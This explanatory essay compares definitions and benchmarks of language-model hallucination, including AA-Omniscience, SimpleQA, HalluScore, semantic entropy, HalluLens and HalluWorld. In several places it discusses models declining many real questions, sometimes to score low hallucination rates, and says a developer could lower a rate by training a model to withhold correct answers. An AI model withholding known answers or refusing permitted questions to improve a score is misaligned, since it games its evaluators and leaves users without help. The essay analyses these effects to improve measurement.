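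The best accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 79%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. The same model has the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It follows that Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It missed 21%, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. (Rounding in the published figures could move this by several points either way.)

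Other models on the same page have the lowest hallucination rates: 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and 8% for a small model called LFM3-1.7B. The third-best net score is 64, so the two Gemini models' net scores can be no higher. Since they gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't answer correctly, they can't have answered more than about 66% of all the questions correctly. The model with the most correct answers therefore has a hallucination rate about fourteen times that of two models that answered considerably fewer questions correctly.

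Other leading models are near the top of this range. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. That 11% is well above Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% at medium effort, so reports of a rate should include the effort setting and the version of the test.

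A newer model can also have more knowledge and guess less often. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy 4 points higher. The comparison used the same test for both models, so it is good evidence of a real change in how often OpenAI's models decline to answer.

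### Why learning more can raise the rate

A model's wrong-over-missed rate can go up when the model gets better. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. After further training, it correctly answers 30 of the questions it used to decline, and its other responses stay the same.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong-over-all | Wrong-over-attempted | Wrong-over-missed |
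|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| After | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 11% | 50% |

The improved model gives no more wrong answers than before, and a larger share of its answers are right. But its "hallucination rate" has risen from 20% to 50%, because the 30 questions it learned to answer are no longer counted in the denominator. Even if the model also corrected two of its ten wrong answers, the rate would still more than double, to 44%.

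Conversely, if the improved model declined 30 questions that it would have answered correctly, its rate would fall back to 20%. Readers would get just as many false answers and 30 fewer correct ones. A developer who trained a model only to lower this rate could therefore succeed by making it withhold correct answers.

The wrong-over-missed rate is still worth publishing because it comes closer than the other rates to isolating a model's tendency to guess instead of declining to answer. The wrong-over-all rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If a tester added 100 easy questions to the test and the model got them all right, its wrong-over-all rate would halve, even though its behaviour on the difficult questions hadn't changed. The wrong-over-missed rate would stay the same because it doesn't count correct answers.

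Comparing these rates between models needs care because each rate covers only the questions that model missed. Claude Fable 5.2 misses about a fifth of the version 1.1 questions, while a weaker model may miss most of them. The questions the stronger model misses are probably harder on average, and some may be hard because a plausible wrong answer is widely repeated. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models missed. "Guesses when it misses" describes the published figure more accurately than "hallucinates", which suggests that a model with a rate of 57% is wrong more than half of the time.

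### Where hedging ends and abstention begins

All of these rates depend on a grader being able to tell a wrong answer from an abstention. Many responses fall in between, and the three tests set the boundary differently. The table applies their written rules to the IEEE award question, whose designated answer is Michio Sugeno.

| Response | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
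| "John J. Hopfield." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| "Many people believe it was John J. Hopfield." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| "I think it was John J. Hopfield, but I am not certain." | Incorrect | Probably incorrect | Error only |
| "I don't know, but it could have been John J. Hopfield." | Incorrect | Not attempted | Error only |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Not attempted | Error only |

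The AA-Omniscience verdict on the fourth response follows an example in the grader's instructions. The question asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues tell the grader to mark this as not attempted, because the model has said it does not know. Under SimpleQA's instructions it would be incorrect, because a response that lists several possibilities does not count as correct even if one of them is right. The same behaviour can therefore raise a model's hallucination rate on one test and lower it on another.

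Both policies have drawbacks. Under HalluScore's lenient policy, a model that attached "I may be wrong" to every answer would hardly ever be counted as hallucinating, but the warning would be worthless because it would accompany right answers as often as wrong ones. SimpleQA avoids this problem by ignoring hedges on wrong names. It therefore treats "I think it was Hopfield, but I am not certain" as just as bad as a flat assertion, even though the case for this definition depends on distinguishing errors that come with a warning from those that don't.

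A hedge is useful to the extent that it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this by asking models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Answers with higher scores were more often right, so a reader would have had reason to take doubt seriously. But the models' accuracy was consistently well below their stated confidence, so a reader could not have taken high scores at face value.

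Scores like these also have no natural cut-off for "confident". If a model gives a wrong name with 60% confidence, the answer is a hallucination at a cut-off of 50% and an ordinary error at a cut-off of 70%. HalluScore has annotators judge confidence from the wording, which is an imperfect guide to how consistently a model gives an answer. A model may state a date without any hedge and state a different one on the next attempt, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, and an annotator who saw only one of those responses would call it confident. Consistency did track accuracy in Wei and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment, where the share of o1-preview's responses that gave its most common answer was roughly equal to the chance that this answer was right.

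The prompt can also affect the wording. *HalluScore* instructs models to answer briefly and without additional details, which makes it harder for them to express doubt, so some answers that would otherwise count as errors may count as hallucinations. But brevity can't be the main explanation for the high rates, because GPT-5 had the lowest rate of all with answers that averaged only 7.9 words.

One of the annotation rules fits the definition poorly. Annotators label a response as free of hallucination if it contains a statement such as "this question cannot be answered". For a question with a known answer, that statement is false, and a model can make it with complete confidence. Unlike "I don't know", which describes the model, it is a claim about the world and could lead a reader to stop looking for the answer. By the logic of this view, it should count as a hallucination whenever the question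 has an answer.

### A model that always abstains

If only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. Its miss rate is 100%, but its wrong-over-all and wrong-over-missed rates are both zero. Its wrong-over-attempted rate is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

Under this definition, a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. That is acceptable, because such a model is useless but misleads nobody. It does become a problem when models are ranked by hallucination rate alone. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' current results. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, and Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on the original test rose clearly with size among models whose parameters are public. LFM3-1.7B therefore probably knows few of the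 answers and ranks well because it declines to answer.

Scores that combine right and wrong answers reduce the problem without removing it. A model that always abstains gets a net score of 0. That would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. In Artificial Analysis's current overall index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the share of misses that were not wrong answers counts for 5%, so a model that always abstained would get a third of the test's credit. How much credit an abstention deserves is a question about scoring, and the answer can differ between a medical service and a pub quiz.

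A simpler remedy is to publish accuracy and the wrong-over-all rate together. With three-way grading, the remaining share is abstentions, and all the other rates can be calculated from these three figures. The model that always abstains would then be listed as 0% right and 0% wrong, so readers would be unlikely to mistake it for a good one.

Neither number shows whether an abstention was necessary. A model may decline a question because it has no idea of the answer or because it is 80% sure but cautious, and three-way grading records both as not attempted. A tester can find out which by asking again and requiring a guess. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0% of the questions. If it had guessed on all of them and only 27% of those guesses had been right, its accuracy would have been about 38%, much the same as GPT-4o's, and its share of wrong answers would have risen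 from 36.1% to about 62%. Nearly all of the difference between the two models' hallucination rates would then have come from Claude's greater willingness to decline.

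## The view that hallucinations differ by whether the model can reach the fact

Two models may both name the wrong prize-winner, but one gives the right name when the user rewords the question, while the other gives a wrong name however the user asks. Three-way grading marks both responses incorrect, although a better prompt might fix the first error and the second probably calls for a search tool or further training. Kim and colleagues agree that only confident errors are hallucinations, and they propose sorting those errors by asking the question again.

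### How the re-asking test works

The test starts with a question that the model has failed to answer correctly. The tester asks it again in different words, with different instructions and with different decoding settings, such as temperature. None of these variants may contain a hint. The label depends on all the responses together:

- If at least one response is correct, the error is a semantic illusion.
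- If no response is correct and none expresses doubt, it is a confabulation.
- If no response is correct but at least one expresses doubt, it is expressed uncertainty, which does not count as a hallucination.

The first name comes from a trick question in psychology: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive.

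The table applies the rules to the IEEE award question (correct answer: Sugeno), with ten variants.

| First response | Responses to the ten variants | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | Hopfield nine times, Sugeno once | Semantic illusion |
| Hopfield | Hopfield ten times | Confabulation |
| Hopfield | Ten different wrong names | Confabulation |
| Hopfield | Hopfield nine times, "I don't know" once | Expressed uncertainty |
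| "I don't know" | "I don't know" nine times, Sugeno once | Semantic illusion |

The last two rows fit poorly with the idea that a hallucination is a confident error. In the fourth row, the user receives a wrong name without warning, but this does not count as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt on another occasion. In the fifth, the user receives an honest "I don't know", and it does count. Both results follow from labelling the question instead of the response. A tester who wants to know how often users are misled still needs the three-way grade of the first response.

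The labels also depend on which variants the tester tries. Trying more variants can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not back, because an earlier correct answer still counts. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the share of missed facts that the model cannot reach.

### What the experiment found

Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question, they combined 30 paraphrases, three answer-only instructions, and five decoding settings (450 combinations). They then labelled the questions again after adding a fourth instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

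The labels changed little after about ten paraphrases. Labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The decoding settings had little effect on the labels. Llama's responses were worded identically across settings only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85% of the time.

The added instruction had a much larger effect. These are the shares of missed questions with each label, using ten paraphrases:

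| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Answer only, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Nearly nine in ten confabulations disappeared when the models were invited to express doubt, so a confabulation rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the instructions. The 0.32 is not an abstention rate, because a single "I don't know" among hundreds of responses is enough for the label.

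Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original questions, without the variants or labels. Seven of them detect hallucinations by estimating the model's uncertainty. They give scores from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more likely hallucination, and their average scores were highest for expressed uncertainty. Under the answer-only instructions, the averages were 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. With the invitation added, they were 0.57, 0.42 and 0.42, and the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations.

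This is awkward for anyone who defines hallucination as confident error, because a detector can score well by flagging responses that already carry a warning. However, the seven detectors varied so much that the standard deviations across them (0.19 to 0.29) are larger than the gaps between the labels. The ranking is therefore an average that may not hold for a particular detector.

The labels were better at predicting which errors a method could correct. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The gap between the two kinds of error also appears with methods that do not reword the question, including some that act on the model's internal calculations. Kim and colleagues argue that the gap therefore does not come only from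 defining confabulations as errors that rewording does not fix.

### What other hallucination papers count

The detectors give "I don't know" high scores, which would be surprising if most researchers already separated confident errors from expressed doubt. To find out whether they do, Kim and colleagues classified 91 papers about text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted departures from a supplied source, and 4% counted contradictions within a response. Just 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty.

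They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, before telling them about the taxonomy. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge (whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it) as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations. The sample is small, and an author can accept both distinctions without accepting this test. Still, the audit is good evidence that readers cannot assume a published hallucination rate excludes "I don't know" answers.

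### Two meanings of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" already had a different technical meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that sets the sampling draws). They explicitly exclude errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text.

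Their measure, semantic entropy, shows how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The tester samples several answers to one question, ten in the main experiments, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model can judge. If P(c) is the probability of the meaning c, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

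A tester without access to token probabilities can use the share of sampled answers in each group as P(c). Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" equally often. The entropy over the wordings is ln 3, or about 1.10, which suggests uncertainty. All three answers have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is 0.

The next table compares the two uses of the word on the award question, assuming the model first answered Hopfield and never expressed doubt in any response.

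| Ten further responses | Semantic entropy | Confabulation in the 2024 sense? | Label under the re-asking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield ten times | 0 | No | Confabulation |
| Hopfield five times, Sugeno five times | 0.69 | Yes | Semantic illusion |
| Ten different wrong names | 2.30 | Yes | Confabulation |

The two uses agree only on the last row. They also conflict on the 2024 paper's opening example, in which a model sometimes gives the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). Farquhar and colleagues call this a confabulation, but under the re-asking test, the correct responses would make it a semantic illusion. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-wrote both papers.

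Both papers connect confabulation with a lack of knowledge, but they use different evidence to identify that lack. Farquhar and colleagues treat switching between answers as the sign that knowledge is missing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model can reach the fact if any answer in the set is correct.

Recent papers have not settled on one meaning of "confabulation". *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) keeps the 2024 sense and calls a confident wrong answer "entrenched" when the model repeats it every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines the two ideas, describing confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, with answers that vary between samples. "Varying error" and "consistent error" would be clearer terms for most purposes.

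The difference affects which errors a detector can find. Semantic entropy works fairly well on errors that vary between samples. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings. But semantic entropy is 0 whether a model names Hopfield every time or Sugeno every time.

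This weakness may matter more as models improve. On TriviaQA, Chauhan found that the best detector based on agreement between samples reached 81% on the same kind of comparison for Llama 3 8B, but only about 65% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan attributes this drop to a larger share of entrenched errors in the stronger models.

### Whether one right answer shows knowledge

The re-asking test treats a model as having access to a fact after one correct response, but that response could be luck. Suppose a model has no information about who won the award and picks a name at random from 20 plausible candidates, so each try has a 5% chance of being correct. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten tries and about 79% in 30. The test would then label the error a semantic illusion, even though every answer was a guess.

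Lucky guesses are less likely when a question has many possible answers. Ten independent guesses at a birthday would succeed less than 3% of the time, but 450, one for each combination in the experiment, would succeed about 71% of the time. The real chance is lower because responses at low temperatures tend to repeat one another. Even under greedy decoding, though, a slight change of wording can make a model switch from one weakly favoured name to another.

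Other researchers set a higher bar:

- *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. For less well-known subjects, it classes an answer as guesswork if it is among the model's top three predictions for only one of several wordings.
- *When to Trust Context* (2025) takes 32 samples and calls a fact "highly known" if at least 85% are correct, and "maybe known" from 30% up to that point.
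- *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) asks for ten correct responses out of ten. Random guessing among five options would achieve this about once in ten million attempts.

Many semantic illusions would fail these stricter tests. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and Llama only 13%. Both rates are well above the 5% in the example, so luck at that rate is unlikely to explain the typical case. But some of the semantic illusions with lower success rates could be lucky guesses.

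Kim and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. They acknowledge that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge, and they define a fact as accessible if some variant elicits it. This definition is consistent, but it counts a lucky guess as access, which weakens the practical conclusion that the model already has the fact and needs only a better prompt.

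They checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away. On the whole, the right answer was about as probable with a paraphrase as with the original wording. This is good evidence against hidden hints, but it does not rule out luck, because a paraphrase that hardly changes the probability of the right answer may do little more than give the model another try. Similarly, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports 104 statistical tests in which rewording made no significant difference to models' overall performance, though it could still have changed the answers to individual questions.

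The gap in correction rates does not rule out luck either. Having the model answer again would sometimes correct an error on a question it had a 15% chance of getting right, but never on one it had no chance of getting right. Such a gap would appear whether the model's occasional right answers were guesses or half-remembered facts.

Taking more samples does not alone solve the problem if one correct answer still counts as success. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested cultural knowledge in 11 languages with *MSQA*. They took up to 32 samples per question and found a wide gap between the best and worst responses, even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested. They concluded that occasional correct answers do not show stable knowledge.

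A better test would compare the right answer with wrong ones. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge as scoring every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the tester words the question. A tester using the re-asking method could make a similar comparison by counting how often each name appears. If Sugeno appears in five of 30 responses and no other name appears more than once, the model probably has some information about the award. If all 30 responses give different names and one of them is Sugeno, the correct response is no evidence of knowledge, but the re-asking test gives both cases the same label.

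### How far the results apply to larger models

The main experiments used only the two small models. Kim and colleagues also tested Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B, but only to check that the labels stabilized after a similar number of paraphrases. The share of each kind of error could be very different in a leading model.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers from Google and the Technion tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer. They counted the fact as stored only if more than half of the gradable responses were right, so one lucky guess in eight was not enough. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Missing facts therefore probably cause a smaller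 share of confabulations in leading models, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

Reasoning before answering also changes which facts a model can reach, and the models in the re-asking experiment were told to give only an answer. Leading models in the Google and Technion study failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Wrong answers about many of the recovered facts could therefore be labeled as confabulations in an answer-only test. In the Gemma 3 models from 4 to 27 billion parameters, however, prompting for step-by-step reasoning made at least one correct response more likely but consistently correct responses less likely. If a test required only one correct response, this would count as better access to the facts even though the model had become less reliable.

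## The view that hallucination is departure from a source or a specified world

The definitions so far compare a response with a fact about the world. An older definition, from summarisation and translation, compares it with the source text the model was given. The task in those fields is to restate the source, whether or not it is true. A good translation of a politician's speech, for example, keeps any false claims the politician made.

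### Contradicting a source and adding to it

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a summary can depart from its source. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms slightly more sharply. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source alone.

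Ji and colleagues give an example based on a short passage about Ebola. According to the passage, the US drug regulator approved the first vaccine in 2019, and scientists had to "sequence the DNA of Ebola" to produce it. The second statement is wrong, because Ebola's genes are made of RNA. Ji and colleagues' example of an intrinsic hallucination gives the approval year as 2021, which contradicts the passage.

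| Statement in a summary | Content of the passage | True? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | The same | Yes | Faithful |
| The regulator approved it in 2021. | 2019 | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Scientists sequenced Ebola's RNA. | DNA | Yes | Intrinsic hallucination |
| The vaccine's brand name is Ervebo. | No brand name | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination |
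| Scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA. | The same | No | Faithful |

Two of the three hallucinations in the table are true, and one of the faithful statements is false.

Translation researchers tend to reserve "hallucination" for more severe errors. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) counts a translation as a hallucination only if it is detached from the source sentence, either because it is fluent text about something else or because it erroneously repeats words and phrases. A single wrong date would be an ordinary mistranslation, though the same error in a summary would be an intrinsic hallucination.

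Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries depart from their sources. Three annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries from four models and marked every span that the article did not support. The best model hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries. The rate for the journalists' own summaries was 76.9%, because these were the articles' opening sentences, which often contain details that the rest of the text does not repeat. For example, one article about the choice of a candidate for London mayor gives the year of the election only in its opening sentence, so the correct "2016" there counts as an extrinsic hallucination.

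The models' additions were much less reliable. Annotators checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) instead found that much hallucinated content was true. Part of the difference may be that Cao and colleagues classified individual names and other entities, while the earlier annotators judged whole summaries, so one false claim outweighed any true addition. For example, one summary correctly added "2016" but failed because it named a non-existent politician, "Zac Goldwin".

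Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. That is sensible for a news digest but riskier for a summary of a patient's records, because a doctor needs to know what the records contain and may have no way to check anything else.

### A stated world and a rule for conflicts

Liu and colleagues, who judge claims against a reference world, treat the source document as one possible world among many. Besides the world itself, their definition requires a tester to specify:

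- the view, which is the part of that world the model can see;
- the conflict policy, which decides which source prevails when two disagree.

The tester then splits the response into separate claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. The response counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model has a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 film and has no capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. The response hallucinates because the claim about the capital is false. The claim about the population alone would not count, because the population is unknown. This differs from the older use of the term, which counts any unsupported addition. To count such additions under this definition, a tester would have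 to add a rule that whatever the source omits is false.

The conflict policy can reverse a verdict, as in the earlier case of a document that names the wrong award-winner. Suppose a passage from a Sherlock Holmes story gives Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where he lived. If the policy favors the passage, "221B Baker Street" is true and "nowhere, because he is a fictional character" is a hallucination. If it favors the real world, the verdicts swap. Neither policy is right for every user, since a student of the story and a historian of Baker Street want different answers. Liu and colleagues recommend telling the model which policy applies. Otherwise a "hallucination" may show only that the model answered under one policy and the tester graded it under another.

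Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that is visible in the output. They distinguish it from planning errors, in which the model has the facts right but chooses a poor action, and incentive errors, in which the model may be uncertain but answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence. Their formal test cannot distinguish hallucinations from incentive errors, because it examines only the claims in the response. A model that confidently guesses a wrong birthday and a model that has stored the wrong date both make a false claim, so the test counts both as hallucinating. They acknowledge that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information. The test therefore detects false claims, whether or not an inaccurate world model caused them.

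### Worlds built for testing

Questions about the real world rarely come with a complete list of relevant facts. Liu and colleagues suggest using a fixed and dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that this measures agreement with the snapshot rather than truth. In an artificial world, a program can hold every relevant fact, so nobody has to judge the answer. For example, a chess position and the rules settle whether White can capture Black's queen on the next move.

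*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a test with 839 questions about grid-based game worlds with rooms, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about records of an AI agent working at a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, had the lowest overall hallucination rate in all three settings. The table shows its rates by type of question.

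| Type of question | Grid worlds | Chess | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off a visible fact | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognising that the answer cannot be determined | 0.1% | Not tested | 23.1% |
| Combining several kinds of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Overall | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread the information it was given. In the grid worlds, most of its errors came from predicting events, such as which squares a flood will cover. With command-line records, most came from failing to say that the record did not contain the answer. It had handled unanswerable questions almost perfectly in the grid worlds, so a low rate in a simple artificial world is weak evidence about messier ones. Weaker models did far worse, and GPT-4o-mini's overall rates were 28.1%, 62.9%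 and 51.8%.

Controlled worlds also let a tester change one condition at a time. GPT-4o's hallucination rate in the grid worlds was 6.8% when it received each scene as a list of objects and 13.6% when it received a map drawn in text characters. In chess, Liu and colleagues added a line of notation in which two pieces had swapped places, and GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% even though the correct board was still visible. Accurate extra text could also raise the rate. On one grid level, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated in 42.0% of its answers with a correct notice board in the scene and in 28.4% without it.

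The labels are less clear-cut in the command-line setting, because a language model wrote the questions and rated whether they were answerable. The published hallucination rate there is 100% minus accuracy, so it counts every answer that doesn't match the key. This makes the test broader than the definition it is meant to apply, because it counts even a needless "cannot determine", which makes no false claim about the files. The rate also includes reasoning errors. A wrong forecast of where floodwater will go is a false claim about the reference world, but many people would call it a miscalculation rather than a hallucination.

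### Judging a model by what it has read

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the user's input or the model's own training data. It treats correctness by some outside authority as a separate matter, called factuality. It keeps the older terms but redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. The change is easy to miss because Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung co-wrote both *HalluLens* and the earlier survey.

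Their examples concern the Summer Olympics, as of December 2024:

- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent host. This is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data. It is a factual error and not a hallucination.
- A model answers that the most recent Games took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This is an extrinsic hallucination.
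- A user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were according to the document. "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination.

Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because they have different remedies. Declining to answer when its confidence is low reduces a model's hallucinations but does not add to its knowledge, whereas a search tool can correct an out-of-date answer.

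For intrinsic hallucination they recommend three existing tests, including one with passages that contradict common knowledge. For extrinsic hallucination they wrote three new ones. PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions. A language model generates a new set from Wikipedia for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on them. LongWiki tests longer answers by checking their claims against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal uses questions about things that do not exist.

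On PreciseWikiQA, the hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that a model answers wrongly. Bang and colleagues report refusals separately and count every refusal as a fault, because they assume the model was trained on the relevant page. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had the lowest hallucination rate of the 13 models, 26.8%, but declined 56.8% of the questions. GPT-4o declined only 4.1%, and 45.2% of its answers were wrong. It still answered the most questions correctly, 52.6% against Llama's 31.6%.

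### Questions about things that do not exist

Asking about an invented animal seems to avoid the need to know what a model has read, because nothing in the training data can describe the animal and any description must be made up. Bang and colleagues created 8,000 names by mixing parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and searched the web to check that none existed. For four of the models, the table shows the share of invented names each treated as real, beside its refusals on PreciseWikiQA.

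| Model | Declined real questions | Accepted mixed names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 94.7% | 78.0% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often. The obscurity of a Latin species name is weak evidence that it is fake, since thousands of real species are just as obscure. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates don't show how often current models accept such names.

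The model that accepted the fewest fakes also declined more than half of the questions about real things, so its good result may come as much from general caution as from recognising fakes. This is clearer with Google's Gemma models, which declined to discuss any of the invented medicines but also decline to discuss real ones. A test that asks about non-existent things therefore also needs matching questions about real ones.

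Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Models that abstained more on non-existent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. They generated 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of existing ones, and kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small and medium-sized open models gave a non-abstaining answer 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means, which presupposes that there is something to explain. Individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

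Jung and Gonen count any information about a non-existent concept as a hallucination "by definition". This is too strict for some of their terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can infer what the phrase would mean without inventing anything. The rule suits a made-up film festival much better, because any date or venue given for it would have to be false.

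### Whether training data can serve as the standard

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a tester usually cannot check whether a response agrees with it. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does the same. But a tester cannot use Wikipedia to determine which falsehoods a model has seen elsewhere in training.

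*HALoGEN* (2025) uses some of the few models with open training data to trace false claims back to the training text. It sorts the claims by whether that text contained the correct fact, an incorrect version or a statement that misleads out of context, or neither. The first two can both apply. For example, a collection of web pages may contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place his birth in Kenya.

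Under the HalluLens definition, a statement is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A model trained on those pages could therefore answer "Kenya" without hallucinating, even though it had also read the correct answer. A larger training set is likely to contain a greater number of popular falsehoods, so under this definition widespread myths are less likely than obscure mistakes to count as hallucinations. PreciseWikiQA departs from the definition by comparing answers with Wikipedia, so it would mark a learned falsehood as a hallucination. It measures something close to ordinary factual accuracy on questions the model should be able to answer.

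Bang and colleagues accept that a model which faithfully repeats a falsehood is not hallucinating, so they reclassify TruthfulQA, a well-known test of common misconceptions, as a test of factuality. This position is consistent and useful to developers, who might fix a learned myth by cleaning the training data and an invented answer by teaching the model to abstain. It is much less useful to someone who asks where Obama was born, because "Kenya" misleads them equally whether the model learned it or invented it, and they have no way to tell which happened.

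The reference-world definition is compatible with both positions. "Kenya" is a hallucination if the tester chooses the real world as the reference, and may not be one if the tester chooses the training data. The drawback is that no one can use the definition to classify the answer until the tester has chosen a reference.

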